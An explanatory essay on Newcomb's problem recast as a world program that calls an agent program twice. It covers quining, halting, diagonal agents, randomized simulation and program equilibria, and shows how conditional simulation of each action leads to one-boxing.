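# Newcomb's problem with a predictor that reads the agent's source code, and how simulating each action leads to one-boxing

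## Newcomb's problem written as a program

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box (action ONE) or both boxes (action TWO). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the agent's action. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast ONE and left the box empty if it forecast TWO. The agent knows all of this.

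The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, which Nozick called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002). Nozick published the problem in 1969. Schmidtz and Wright point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes were opaque in his version. Making the $1,000 visible makes the problem easier to follow without changing its structure.

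People have disagreed about it ever since. Nozick tallied the first 148 letters that readers sent to *Scientific American* after it ran the puzzle in 1973, and Gardner printed the results in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of these readers, 89 chose ONE, 37 chose TWO, and five favored some form of cheating. Another 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four held that merely assuming such a predictor exists leads to a contradiction. The worry about contradiction returns in a sharper form when the agent is a program.

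### Two arguments and two theories

| | Predictor forecast ONE | Predictor forecast TWO |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does ONE | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent does TWO | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument for TWO compares the two actions within each column of this table. By the time the agent chooses, the million is either in the box or it isn't. If it is, TWO pays $1,001,000 and ONE pays $1,000,000. If it isn't, TWO pays $1,000 and ONE pays nothing. TWO is better by $1,000 in both columns, so the agent doesn't need to know which column it is in. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) illustrates this by supposing that the opaque box has no back and that a friend of the agent can look inside but cannot signal. Whatever the friend sees, the agent will get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Nozick commented on the letters that people who accept this argument fully expect to end up with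 $1,000 and still think TWO is right, so they are not trying to outwit the predictor.

The expected-value argument for ONE weights each payoff by its probability given the action. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, ONE is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average and TWO is worth $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. For a predictor who is right nine times in ten, Schmidtz and Wright get $900,000 for ONE and $101,000 for TWO. Many of the letter-writers worked out that ONE is worth more whenever *p* is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

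The states in a decision table must be independent of the acts, according to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Decision theorists disagree about what "independent" means. Evidential decision theorists choose the action with the highest expected utility, using the probability of each state conditional on the action. Roughly, they do whatever they would be most glad to learn they had done. Causal decision theorists also maximise expected utility, but they count an action as changing a state's probability only to the extent that it would cause that state. The predictor finished before the agent began, so by the causal calculation neither action changes the probability that the million is there, and TWO is worth $1,000 more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces this treatment to a 1972 letter by Robert Stalnaker, which Allan Gibbard and William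 Harper elaborated and made public in 1978.

Nozick's best case for ignoring the information in the conditional probabilities concerns a man who knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene that causes it also inclines people toward scholarship. The man would like to be an academic, but he becomes a baseball player because an academic career would be evidence that S was his father, and so that he will die young. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree, since who his father was has been settled for decades. Causal decision theorists think that someone who declines the $1,000 is making the same mistake. Their opponents reply that a prediction worked out from the agent's own reasoning is not much like a gene.

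### The world program

That reply is difficult to assess while the predictor is a superintelligence from another galaxy and the agent is a person. Both become easier to examine if the agent is a computer program, A, and the whole problem is a second program, U, which contains A and returns A's winnings. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, set Newcomb's problem up in this way, with a deterministic world and a deterministic agent inside it. With the names used here, the world program is:

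```
def U():
    prediction = A()               # the predictor works out what A does
    if prediction == ONE:
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0

    action = A()                   # A makes its actual choice
    if action == ONE:
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

U calls A twice. The first call stands for the predictor, and the second for the agent in front of the boxes.

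If the agent is a program whose only line is `return ONE`, the first call returns ONE, so U sets `opaque` to 1,000,000. The second call also returns ONE, and U returns 1,000,000. If the agent's only line is instead `return TWO`, the first call returns TWO, so U sets `opaque` to 0. The second call also returns TWO, and U returns 0 + 1,000 = 1,000.

U can reach only two of the four cells in the payoff table. A is deterministic and takes no input, so it returns the same value at both calls, and no agent of this sort can receive $1,001,000 or $0. Nozick stipulated separately that a predictor who foresees a random choice leaves the box empty, but that case doesn't arise for a program with no source of randomness. The table also omits the possibility that A never returns anything, in which case U never gets past its first line.

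U does not settle the matter in favour of ONE. A committed causal decision theorist still takes both boxes when the predictor is perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Howard Sobel for the view that an agent who takes one box, and is certain to find the million in it, would still have done better by taking both. A defender of TWO looks at the last four lines of U, holds `opaque` fixed at whatever number the earlier lines gave it, and observes that the second branch returns 1,000 more. A defender of ONE points out that A occurs twice in the program as a whole.

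Writing the problem out does help with another complaint, that the predictor pays people to be irrational. U depends only on the value A returns, not on how A reaches it or which decision theory its programmer favoured. Filan (2026), in *49*, the forty-ninth episode of the podcast AXRP, discusses this with Caspar Oesterheld, who works on games between programs. Filan's example of an unfair problem is one where somebody works out which decision theory the agent uses, punches users of one theory, and gives everybody else a million dollars. Oesterheld thinks most people would agree that the outcome should depend on the agent's behaviour instead. U meets that condition, though Oesterheld doesn't consider it sufficient for fairness.

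### Reading a program and running it

A program's source code is the text its programmer wrote. A predictor that reads source code receives that text as a string of characters and computes a forecast from it. It can do this in more than one way, and the differences matter later.

The crudest way to read a program is to look only at its characters. Filan and Oesterheld discuss games in which two players each submit a program, and each program receives the other's text before it picks a move. One such game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, although both would gain if both cooperated. The earliest papers on these games all found the same solution for it: cooperate if the other program's text is identical to this one's, and otherwise defect. This works, but one stray space in an otherwise identical program breaks it. Checking for keywords is even less reliable.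 Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entrants checked their opponents for particular words, and the winning program, as he remembers it, contained those words and defected anyway.

A second way is to run the program, as the line `prediction = A()` does. If A finishes, the prediction is correct, and this method requires no understanding of how A works. But the predictor has to do all of A's computation, and if A runs forever, the predictor does too.

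The alternative to both is to reason about the program's text without running it. Consider an agent that counts from one up to 10<sup>100</sup> and then returns ONE. No physical computer would finish running it, but anyone who can read the code can see what it returns. Reasoning can also establish facts about a program when part of its code is unknown. We can prove from the text of U, without seeing A's code, that if A returns ONE then U returns 1,000,000, and that if A returns TWO then U returns 1,000. Slepnev built his 2010 agent around a search for theorems of this form.

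The predictor inside U could also be a different program from A, perhaps a much faster one, that returns the same value. An agent reading U would then not find its own name on the first line, and would first have to establish that the predictor's output always matches its own. The discussion under Slepnev's post covers this case, using a version of U in which the agent appears under several different descriptions.

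### How a program can contain its own text

To deduce anything about U, A needs U's text. But U contains A, so A would have to contain the text of U, which contains the text of A, and so on. This seems impossible for a finite program.

Programmers have a standard way around this, a technique called quining. Tychonievich (2012) credits the word to Douglas Hofstadter, who coined it in honour of the logician Willard Van Orman Quine. Quine had found a way for a sentence to speak about itself without using "this sentence" or any similar phrase: take the words "yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" and put the same words, in quotation marks, in front of them. The result is a sentence about a sentence, and the sentence it is about turns out to be itself. The same trick in the programming language Python takes two lines:

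```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with the template in quotation marks and prints the result, an exact copy of the two-line program. This avoids an infinite regress because the program stores only one copy of the template and builds the rest of its text from it.

A program that has rebuilt its own text can print it, store it in a variable, analyse it, run it, or pass it to another program. The logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, published in 1938, guarantees that this is always possible. For any mechanical procedure F that turns program texts into program texts, some program *e* behaves exactly as F(*e*) does, where F(*e*) is the program F makes from *e*'s text. A programmer can therefore begin any program with the line "let `me` be my own source code" and be sure that a finite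 program fits the description. Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice*, written under the pseudonym Cousin it, uses this for a program that obtains its own text by quining and then searches for proofs about what it will return.

In Newcomb's problem, A stores the dozen lines of U as a template with a gap for the agent's code. A reconstructs its own source code and inserts it into the gap, which gives it a complete description of the world, including itself. A "knows" U only in the sense that it has this text and can compute with it.

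### Halting and oracles

A program halts if it eventually stops, and some programs never do. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a program H could do this from a program's text. Then one could write a program D that rebuilds its own text, runs H on it, and loops forever if H answers "halts" but stops if H answers "does not halt". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. An agent that works out the predictor's prediction and then does the opposite uses the same construction.

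An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of some fixed kind, including questions no program could answer. A program can ask it a question and get the answer in a single step, but cannot inspect or run its workings. Turing introduced the idea in 1939. A halting oracle determines whether any given ordinary program halts. It can also determine whether a formal system (a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference) proves some statement. A program can search all possible proofs in order and stop when it reaches one for that statement. The system proves the statement if and only if that program halts, which the oracle can determine. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gave both A and U access to a halting oracle. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a proposal by Wei Dai.) However, a halting oracle cannot decide in general whether programs that consult it halt,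 because Turing's argument applies to those programs too.

### What the agent should compute

Yudkowsky notes that all decision theories agree on binding oneself to ONE when there is still time for that to influence the predictor, so a programmer who wanted the million could simply submit `return ONE`. But that agent does no deciding, and it would also return ONE in a world where both boxes had been filled at random. Slepnev required an agent that gets as high a payoff as it can in many different worlds, without its programmer knowing beforehand which world it will be in. Such an agent starts with the text of U and the text of A, and the problem is what it should compute before it chooses. It can run programs, look for proofs and, in some models, consult an oracle.

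## What happens when the agent runs the predictor on its own code

A has the text of U, including the predictor, so before choosing it can run the predictor on its own unaltered code to find out whether the million is in the box. This is plain simulation, and whether it works depends on how the predictor makes its forecast.

### When each program runs the other

Suppose the predictor forecasts by running the agent, as it does in U, and the agent begins by running the predictor.

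```
def predictor(agent):
    return agent()                 # run the agent, report its action

def A():
    prediction = predictor(A)      # run the predictor on this program
    return ONE                     # choose, having seen the prediction
```

The first line of A calls the predictor. The predictor calls A, whose first line calls the predictor, which calls A again:

A → predictor → A → predictor → A → …

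Each call can return only after the call it started has returned, so none of them ever does. This particular A would take ONE whatever the prediction, but its last line never runs, so changing that line makes no difference. The two programs are only a few lines long, but they run each other endlessly, which is a regress of execution. On a real computer, the memory that tracks unfinished calls would fill up and the program would crash. U never reaches the step where it fills the box, so A doesn't even collect the $1,000 that `return TWO` would have earned.

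Oesterheld described to Filan the same failure in the prisoner's dilemma between programs. The most natural program there runs its opponent and copies its move. This works well if one player submits the program first and the other then writes a reply, but two copies of it loop forever. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor already runs the agent and acts on the result, so the agent can't safely do the same with the predictor.

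How much this matters depends on whether predictors have to simulate the agent. *Formalizing Newcomb's* (cousin_it, 2009) lists four ways a predictor might work. It might observe the agent's action through a time loop, simulate the agent, or scan the agent's brain and calculate a forecast without simulating anything. It might also be a scanner in a universe with room for only one such device, so that nobody could copy or model it. Paul Crowley, a reader, added a conjuror who slips the money in after the choice and a predictor that enforces its guess with orbital mind control lasers. Another reader, Toby Ord, pointed out that the predictor might have been lucky with its last hundred people.

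For predictors that use a time loop or a simulator, cousin_it thought one-boxing was plainly right. With a time loop, the agent's action causes the contents of the box. With a simulator, the agent cannot tell while deciding whether it is the real agent or the copy inside the predictor, and if it is the copy, its answer determines whether the million goes in the box.

That argument works only if the two situations look alike to the agent. One commenter, JGWeissman, gave an example of what an agent could do if it had a clue about which situation it was in. The predictor flips a coin and shows the agent the result, but shows the simulated agent the opposite. The agent takes ONE on heads and TWO on tails. If the real coin landed heads, the copy saw tails and took both boxes, so the agent picks up an empty box and gets $0. If the real coin landed tails, the copy saw heads and took ONE, so the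 box is full and the agent gets $1,001,000. The average is $500,500, about half of what an agent gets by always taking ONE. With a biased coin, the average is $1,001,000 times the probability of tails, so this strategy beats always taking ONE only if tails comes up more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

### A predictor that always answers

A scanner is different because it stops. Let the predictor now be any program that takes an agent's source code, always halts, and returns either ONE or TWO. It doesn't matter how it does this. A diagonal agent finds out what the predictor returns for it and does the opposite:

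```
def D():
    if predictor(D) == ONE:
        return TWO
    else:
        return ONE
```

The argument against the predictor takes four steps.

1. D can obtain its own source code by quining, so it can run the predictor on itself.
2. The predictor always halts, so D gets an answer, and D halts too.
3. If the answer is ONE, D returns TWO, and the predictor was wrong.
4. If the answer is TWO, D returns ONE, and the predictor was wrong.

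So every predictor that D can run to the end is wrong about D. D gets one of the two payoffs that were impossible in U, $1,001,000 if the predictor returns ONE or $0 if it returns TWO. It would be strange to program an agent to get the $0. cousin_it called learning that one is a predicted two-boxer, and then leaving with only an empty box, "an impressive feat considering the circumstances".

A diagonal agent is written to defeat a predictor that is already fixed, so a different predictor can still be right about that agent. Since D halts, a predictor that runs D will predict it correctly. This second predictor has a diagonal agent of its own, but when it runs that agent, the two call each other forever, as in the first listing. A predictor that runs its agents is therefore never wrong but sometimes gives no answer, while any predictor that always answers is wrong about at least one of the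 agents that can run it.

### Predicting one agent and predicting all of them

This is Turing's construction with the two actions in place of halting and looping. It doesn't make Newcomb's problem contradictory, because Turing's theorem rules out only a program that solves the halting problem for every program, and a predictor in Newcomb's problem has to be right only about the agents that play. An agent whose code is `return ONE`, for example, is easy to predict. Yudkowsky made this point in the comments under cousin_it's post, using Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result which implies that no program can determine the output of every program. He wrote that the theorem rules out predicting all possible computations but not predicting humans, who hold fairly firm opinions about Newcomb's problem.

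Much of the thread is a dispute about this. cousin_it argued that if a scanner is repeatable in principle, the agent can build an identical one, use it on itself and then do as it pleases. cousin_it concluded that a perfect scanner would create a contradiction in reality, so scanners are impossible. brianm answered that the argument shows only that the scanner can't be perfect, and that one that is right 99.9999999 per cent of the time works just as well for the problem. Another commenter suspected that any scan detailed enough to forecast an action is already a simulation. SoullessAutomaton replied by predicting that this commenter would not choose to commit suicide in the next 24 hours, and asked whether that prediction was a simulation.

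The diagonal argument supports cousin_it on one point, that no scanner is right about every agent that can copy it. But it gives no reason to think that a scanner would fail on an agent that isn't trying to defeat it. brianm's answer also needs a qualification, because a scanner can have a high success rate across the population and still be wrong every time about the diagonal agent that copies it.

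The simplest way to keep the predictor reliable is to give it more resources than the agent. If the agent has a million steps in which to decide and the predictor needs a billion, the agent can start running the predictor but can't finish. Giving the predictor an oracle that the agent lacks also works, because the agent then can't run the predictor's code.

JGWeissman suggested a time limit, under which the predictor runs the agent for at most *N* steps and returns TWO if the agent hasn't finished by then. An agent that starts by running this predictor on itself can't finish within *N* steps. To do so, it would have to wait while the predictor simulated its entire run, which takes at least as long as the run itself, and then act on the answer, so its run would have to be longer than itself. The predictor therefore returns TWO, and the opaque box is empty. If the limit also applies to the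 agent's real decision, the overrun counts as TWO there as well and the agent gets $1,000. If it doesn't, the agent's own call to the predictor eventually returns TWO. The A of the first listing, which chooses ONE whatever the predictor returns, would then get nothing, because running the predictor made it exceed the limit.

Another commenter, orthonormal, preferred a predictor that doesn't offer the game to an agent if it predicts that the agent will do the opposite of its forecast. cousin_it objected that this punishes agents for how they think, and that a problem which forbids certain thoughts no longer tests perfect rationality. JGWeissman answered that a line of thought ending in paradox isn't a winning strategy anyway, and that cousin_it should complain only when the predictor forbids a line of thought that would have won. I expect most readers to side with JGWeissman, because the refusal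 depends on what the agent would do given each prediction, so any two agents that would do the same things get the same treatment.

### Four ways to respond to a prediction

The agent's response function gives the action it would take on discovering each possible prediction. With two predictions and two actions, there are four such functions. A prediction is correct if the agent, on discovering it, takes the predicted action. A correct prediction is therefore a fixed point of the response function, an input that the function returns unchanged.

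| Response function | Action if prediction is ONE | Action if prediction is TWO | Correct predictions | Winnings if the predictor is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ONE | ONE | ONE | ONE | $1,000,000 |
| Always TWO | TWO | TWO | TWO | $1,000 |
| Do as predicted | ONE | TWO | ONE and TWO | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | TWO | ONE | none | no correct prediction exists |

Only the diagonal agent in the last row makes a correct prediction impossible. For the agent that does as predicted, either prediction would be correct, so its winnings depend on which one the predictor picks.

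A predictor can fail to find a fixed point even when one exists. The agent in the first listing has the response function "always ONE", so ONE is the only correct prediction, but the simulating predictor never reaches it. A predictor that reads the code could instead skip the agent's first line, work out what the remaining lines return if `prediction` is ONE and if it is TWO, and report a value that comes back unchanged. The agent can do something similar by running the world once for each action, which is called conditional simulation.

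The variant with transparent boxes shows what the table means for an agent that learns the prediction before it acts. The agent can see whether the million is there, so it knows the prediction without running the predictor. If it reasons by dominance, it takes both boxes, because TWO pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. Its response function is therefore "always TWO", and the only correct prediction is TWO, so it finds the million missing and leaves with $1,000. With opaque boxes, an agent that runs a halting predictor on itself and then reasons by dominance is in the same position.

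Evidential decision theory does no better here. Once the agent has seen the million, the probability that the million is there is 1 whichever action it takes, so the expected-value argument for ONE no longer applies, and TWO is worth $1,000 more. To get the million, an agent must be one that would leave the visible $1,000 behind even when it knows the other box is full. Defenders of TWO regard that as a plain mistake at the moment of choice, however well such agents do. The table gives them no reason to change their minds, because it shows only which agents ever see a full box.

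Crowley's advice for transparent boxes was to take one box if and only if the big box is empty. This is "do the opposite" again, but this time extra computing power can't help the predictor, because the agent can see the forecast by looking at the boxes. The contradiction goes away if the predictor instead fills the big box exactly when the agent would take ONE on seeing it full. Crowley's agent would take both boxes in that case, so it finds the big box empty, takes ONE and gets $0. The predictor no longer has to forecast what the agent will actually do, only what it would do on seeing a full box.

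Allowing probabilities also gives the last row a fixed point. orthonormal proposed that a predictor that foresees ONE with probability *p* should put the million in with probability *p*. An agent that discovers *p* could then take ONE with probability 1 − *p*. JGWeissman noticed that *p* = 0.5 is stable in this case, because 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

### Stopping at random

Randomness can end the regress of execution as well. Keep the predictor that simply runs the agent, and give the agent a small chance *e* of answering without looking:

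```
def A():
    if random() < e:               # with probability e, stop here
        return ONE
    return predictor(A)            # otherwise copy the prediction
```

The calls nest as before, but each run of A has probability *e* of ending the chain. The chain ends at the *k*-th run with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*k*−1</sup> × *e*, so the average number of runs is 1/*e*. The probability of more than *n* runs is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the program halts with probability 1. If *e* = 0.01, the average is 100 runs, and about 0.7 per cent of chains have more than 500 runs.

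The run that ends the chain returns ONE. The predictor passes ONE to the run above, which copies it, and so on up to the top, so the result is ONE whatever the depth. U calls A twice, with different random numbers and probably different depths, but both calls return ONE, and A gets $1,000,000.

Now let the agent return the opposite of the prediction in its last line. It still halts. Call the probability that it returns ONE *x*. It returns ONE if it stops at once, which has probability *e*, or if it goes on and the predictor reports TWO, which has probability (1 − *e*)(1 − *x*). So

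*x* = *e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 1/(2 − *e*).

For *e* = 0.01 this is about 0.5025. Odd-length chains end in ONE and even-length chains end in TWO. Odd lengths are slightly more likely because the shortest chain is one run. The predictor's run and the agent's run use separate random numbers, so the forecast is right only about half the time. The agent wins about $503,000 on average.

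The copying agent gets the million because its programmer wrote ONE in the line that stops the chain. If that line said TWO, every run would return TWO and the agent would get $1,000. "Do as predicted" has two fixed points, ONE and TWO, and the stopping line determines which one the agent reaches. Filan similarly remarked that programs that cooperate by proving things about each other set up a self-fulfilling prophecy, so it had better be the good one.

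### Results about programs that simulate each other

Oesterheld published the copying program for the prisoner's dilemma in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). The program cooperates with a small probability and otherwise does what the opponent does against it. This resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The paper also generalises the method, turning other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single game, and proves that these programs inherit properties of the original strategies.

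A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs from which no player can gain by switching to another program alone. Two copies of the copying program form one. In the payoffs Oesterheld used with Filan, each player either gives itself $1 (defects) or gives the other player $3 (cooperates). An opponent that cooperates with probability *q* gets 1 − *q* dollars on average from its own moves. The copying program cooperates with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*, which gives the opponent three times that many dollars on average. The opponent's total is 1 + 3*e* + *q*(2 − 3*e*). If *e* is below two thirds, this rises with *q*, so the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it $3. With *e* = 0.01, a program that always defects gets $1.03.

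Unlike programs that compare source code character by character, the copying program is unaffected by a stray space. It also cooperates with programs built on different principles. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. This is easy to prove against the copying program, so both cooperate. If the prover cooperates, the copying program does too, either because it stopped at random or because it copied.

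*A failed solution to open-source game theory* criticises this approach for its potentially long run times, and Filan found it wasteful that a smaller *e* means more going back and forth for the same answer. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could avoid most of this work by recognising the pattern, drawing the depth of the chain directly from the right distribution, and determining that the answer is "cooperate" at any depth.

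With three players, this waste can keep the programs from ever halting. Each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 2 − 2*e* new ones on average, or 1.98 for *e* = 0.01, and the number of simulations nearly doubles at every level. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) fixes this by having each program draw its depth in advance and pass a shortened list of random numbers to the programs it simulates, so that they start at a smaller depth. The paper proves that such programs halt against each other with probability 1. The expected running time is still infinite if at least two of the programs have *e* below one half, because the same simulations are run repeatedly. Storing each result for reuse makes it finite.

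They also showed that if all players see the same random numbers, these programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold that player down to. This is not true in general without shared random numbers. In one of their examples, three pirates get ten gold pieces each by cooperating. A pirate who uses a private random number to defect three times in four gets more than ten, because the other two run separate simulations and cannot coordinate a punishment.

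The result still holds without shared randomness if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Newcomb's problem has this form because the agent gets $1,000,000 if the predictor fills the box, plus $1,000 if the agent takes both boxes. An agent that takes both boxes with probability *q*, using random numbers the predictor never sees, gets $1,000,000 − $999,000 × *q* on average. It would get the same average if the predictor saw the numbers.

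More recent work has kept the framework and moved towards applications. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) brings language models into these games, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) considers programs that are only partly transparent to each other. The 2026 paper also notes that if neither player can gain by deviating alone from a pair of actions in the original game, two programs that always play those actions form a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are therefore still an equilibrium, even if each can fully read the other's code.

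In Newcomb's problem, the copying program earns less than it could when the predictor returns the same answer for everybody. If that answer is ONE, the program gives up $1,000 for no reason. If it is TWO, the program gets $1,000 when it copies and $0 when it stops at random, for an average of $990. Filan thought it "pretty sad" that the original program cooperates even with an opponent that always cooperates. Oesterheld was less sure, since a program that meets such an opponent may be inside a simulation that another program is using to test it. He agreed that exploiting unconditional cooperators would be desirable, but said that doing it in a principled way is difficult, because the program would have to know what its opponent would do if the program defected, and the program may be certain not to defect.

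Oesterheld also distinguished two questions that this literature tends to conflate: which code a person outside the game should submit, and what a program inside the game should do, given that others may be simulating it. The copying program is a good answer to the first question but doesn't address the second, because it never compares what ONE would earn with what TWO would earn.

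## Simulating the world once for each possible action

Conditional simulation lets the agent A compare what ONE and TWO would earn. For each action, A copies the world program U, replaces every call to A with that action, runs the altered copy and records the payoff it returns. A then returns the action with the higher payoff.

```
def A():
    winnings = {}
    for option in [ONE, TWO]:
        world = replace(U_TEXT, "A()", option)   # no call to A is left
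        winnings[option] = run(world)
    return best(winnings)                        # the option that earned most
```

When `option` is ONE, the altered copy begins with `prediction = ONE`, so it sets `opaque` to 1,000,000. The line that originally called A for its actual choice is now `action = ONE`, so the copy returns 1,000,000. When `option` is TWO, the copy begins with `prediction = TWO`, sets `opaque` to 0, reaches `action = TWO` and returns 0 + 1,000. A compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and returns ONE.

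Both calls in the real U therefore return ONE, the opaque box is full, and A collects $1,000,000. The payoff A calculated for ONE had to be correct, because replacing each call with the value it actually returns doesn't change how U runs. A uses the payoff for TWO only for comparison, since that run never takes place.

A doesn't need its own source code for this, because U refers to A by name and A only has to find that name. If somebody has pasted A's code into U instead, A needs quining to know its own code, so that it can recognize the copy and cut it out.

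### Why it halts

In plain simulation, each call to the agent starts another. An altered copy of U contains no call to A, so it runs through its dozen lines and stops. The real U calls A twice, and each call runs two altered copies, making four runs. With *n* actions and *k* calls to the agent, there are *n* × *k* runs.

This argument assumes that the rest of U halts. If U also contains a program that runs forever, the altered copies run forever too. Suppose instead that U loops forever only after the agent takes TWO. An agent whose code is `return ONE` never enters that branch and gets the million. The conditional simulator calculates 1,000,000 for ONE, then simulates TWO and never finishes. It can't check for such branches in advance, because a check that worked on every world program would solve the halting problem. It could stop each copy after a fixed number of steps, but it might stop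 one that was about to finish.

### Dai's proposal

The idea goes back to Wei Dai's 2009 proposal, which became updateless decision theory. Dai asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which has its own source code and a string of memories and sensory data, and must choose an output. Dai started from the consequences of S returning one output rather than another, because the advice to "run S" doesn't help when the problem is to work out what S should be. Any program that calls S on the same input will receive the same output, so the agent can trace how each possible output would affect the rest of that program's run.

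Dai treats the physical universe as another program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent finds every place in that program that calls S with its current input, and chooses the output that makes the program run the way it prefers. In Newcomb's problem, the agent finds that the world program calls S twice, once inside the predictor and once when the agent actually chooses. It computes that returning ONE wins more money, so it returns ONE.

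Conditional simulation is a special case of this. Dai's agent may be unsure which program describes its world, so it has a list of programs and a utility function over all their histories together. It may also be unable to run these programs, so it uses a "mathematical intuition" to assign probabilities to how each one would run given each of the agent's possible outputs, then maximises expected utility. Dai left the mathematical intuition unspecified and called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem. A second open problem was how to translate preferences about physical things into preferences about programs. Neither problem arises with U, because A knows which program it is in, can run the altered copies, and has a utility that depends only on the number they return.

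*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) traces one part of Dai's proposal to Yudkowsky and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn: the principle that a decision theory should vary the output of the agent's algorithm, rather than the physical output of its hardware as causal decision theory does. The paper's example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays $1 more whatever the opponent does, so causal decision theory favours it. A world program for this game calls A twice, once for each player. Conditional simulation replaces both calls with the same action, which yields 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so A cooperates. The code of A is the same as in Newcomb's problem apart from the names of the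 actions.

### Output, source code and assumption

U takes no input, so no part of it is marked as the part to vary. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that most optimisation starts with a function from actions to rewards and looks for the action that scores highest. An agent inside its environment isn't given such a function, so A has to construct one from U, and it can do this in more than one way.

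A can copy U and replace each call to A with ONE or TWO, as in the listing above, leaving everything else the same. If the predictor takes source code as its input, A can instead give it the one-line program `return ONE` in place of A's own source code. A can also leave all the code unchanged, assume in a proof that A returns ONE, and derive what U would return, as Slepnev's 2010 agent does.

Varying the output and varying the source code often come to the same thing. They come apart when the predictor responds to the form of the code as well as to what it returns. Take a predictor with a dislike of long programs:

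```
def predictor(text):
    if number_of_lines(text) > 1:
        return TWO                 # no million for long programs
    return run(text)
```

The conditional simulator is six lines long. Let U pass A's text to this predictor, and then call A for the actual choice.

| | Figure if A varies its output | Figure if A varies the source code |
|---|---|---|
| ONE | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| TWO | $1,000 | $1,000 |

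If A varies the source code, the simulated predictor receives `return ONE`, finds a single line, runs it and forecasts ONE. A concludes that ONE yields $1 million and takes one box. But the real predictor receives A's six lines and forecasts TWO, so A gets nothing. If A varies its output, the simulated predictor receives A's actual source code in both runs and forecasts TWO each time. A then takes both boxes for $1,000, the most that any program longer than one line can get here. Its programmer could have won the million by submitting `return ONE`, but once A is running, it is too late to submit a shorter program.

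This predictor differs from the one in Newcomb's problem, which responds only to the decision. With Newcomb's predictor, the two methods agree, because a six-line program that returns ONE gets the same forecast as `return ONE`. When the methods disagree, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, favor changing the output. Their agent considers "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" rather than what would happen if it used a different process.

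Varying the output can also fail, because a predictor may work out what A returns by analysing A's source code without running it. Such a predictor contains no call for A to replace. Giving the predictor `return ONE` in place of A's source code produces the right payoff without any search for calls.

Replacing a call also removes everything the call would have done besides returning a value. Soares and Fallenstein describe an environment where an agent might overheat and some actions take more computation than others. They doubt that causal decision theory can handle this case if it treats the action as a single point and ignores the transistors that produce it. The altered copies of U have a similar defect because the agent in them decides instantly and for free. Both figures would therefore be too high for a version of U that charged A for computing time.

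### Copies the agent misses

The argument so far depends on A replacing every copy of itself. Suppose A replaces only the call that makes the actual choice and holds the prediction fixed. If the prediction is held at ONE, the simulations return $1,000,000 for ONE and $1,001,000 for TWO. If it is held at TWO, they return $0 and $1,000. TWO returns $1,000 more in both cases, which is the dominance argument written as a program.

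Now suppose A replaces the call for the actual choice but leaves the predictor's call in place. The first line of the altered copy is then still `prediction = A()`. This calls A, which makes an altered copy for ONE and runs it, and the first line of that copy calls A again:

U → A → copy for ONE → A → copy for ONE → …

The regress of execution is back, and A never gets as far as trying TWO.

| What A does with the predictor's call | Figure for ONE | Figure for TWO | Result in the real U |
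|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces it with the action | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | takes ONE, gets $1,000,000 |
| Holds it at ONE | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | takes TWO, gets $1,000 |
| Holds it at TWO | $0 | $1,000 | takes TWO, gets $1,000 |
| Leaves it running | none | none | never chooses |

An agent that treats the prediction as fixed at ONE takes both boxes expecting $1,001,000, but gets $1,000. If it instead treats the prediction as fixed at TWO, it still takes both boxes but correctly expects $1,000. The two-boxers whose letters Nozick read were in this second situation.

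*Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes causal decision theory for such agents as simulating the environment with a different output signal from the agent's decision-making component. It requires the simulation to match the real world when the signal is the action the agent really takes. Any sensible method should pass this test, but the test doesn't determine which calls to replace. Suppose A in fact takes ONE. Replacing both calls gives $1,000,000 for ONE and $1,000 for TWO, while replacing only the actual choice gives $1,000,000 for ONE and $1,001,000 for TWO. Both methods pass the test because they give the correct payoff for ONE, even though their payoffs for TWO differ by $1,000,000.

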